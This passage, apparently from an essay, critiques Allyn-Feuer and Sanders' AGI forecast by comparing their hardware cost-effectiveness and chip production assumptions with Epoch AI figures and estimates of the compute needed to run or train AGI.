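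Some of their hardware assumptions already look too low. They expected performance per dollar to rise about 27 per cent a year, or 38-fold in fifteen years. Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year would give about 400-fold over the same period. The two measures differ, since Epoch AI averages over all chips sold and counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made. But Nvidia's chips alone show a similar rise. A dollar spent on GB300s in late 2025 bought 2.9 times as much computing power as one spent on H100s in early 2023. Three years of data cannot establish a fifteen-year trend, especially when most of the gain came from a single generation of chips.

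Production has also grown quickly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that in early 2023 Nvidia was making the equivalent of about a million A100s (the H100's predecessor) a year. Epoch AI reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips, together equivalent to two million H100s, or about six million A100s. But at the 50 chips per silicon wafer that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, a year of shipments at that rate would take only about 64,000 wafers. Their middle scenario needs two million wafers a year, so their forecast about production could still be right.

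Correcting the hardware figures would not change the forecast much. By the forecasters' own method, the chance of a cheap enough AGI would rise from 16 to 30 per cent if chips were certain to become 1,000 times more cost-effective. The result depends mainly on how much computation an AGI needs to run. The forecasters were so unsure of this that they spread their probability almost evenly over a range from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation to more than ten thousand times a brain's computation.

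Today's models use an amount of computation at the bottom of that range. A model that uses 10^11 parameters for each token and produces 50 tokens per second needs about 10^13 FLOP per second, ten million times less than the lower estimate for the brain. Models that METR has tested can complete some tasks that take people many hours. These models are not AGI, and the abilities they lack may take much more computation, but their performance so far is evidence against the assumption that human-level work requires anything like 10^20 FLOP per second.

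The forecast also gives little support to the premise that no hardware could ever supply enough computation for learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider AGI possible and even likely, and they estimate that training it would take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, at least a million times less than the evolution anchor. A system that cost $2.5 million an hour to run would fail their test even though someone had managed to train an AGI.
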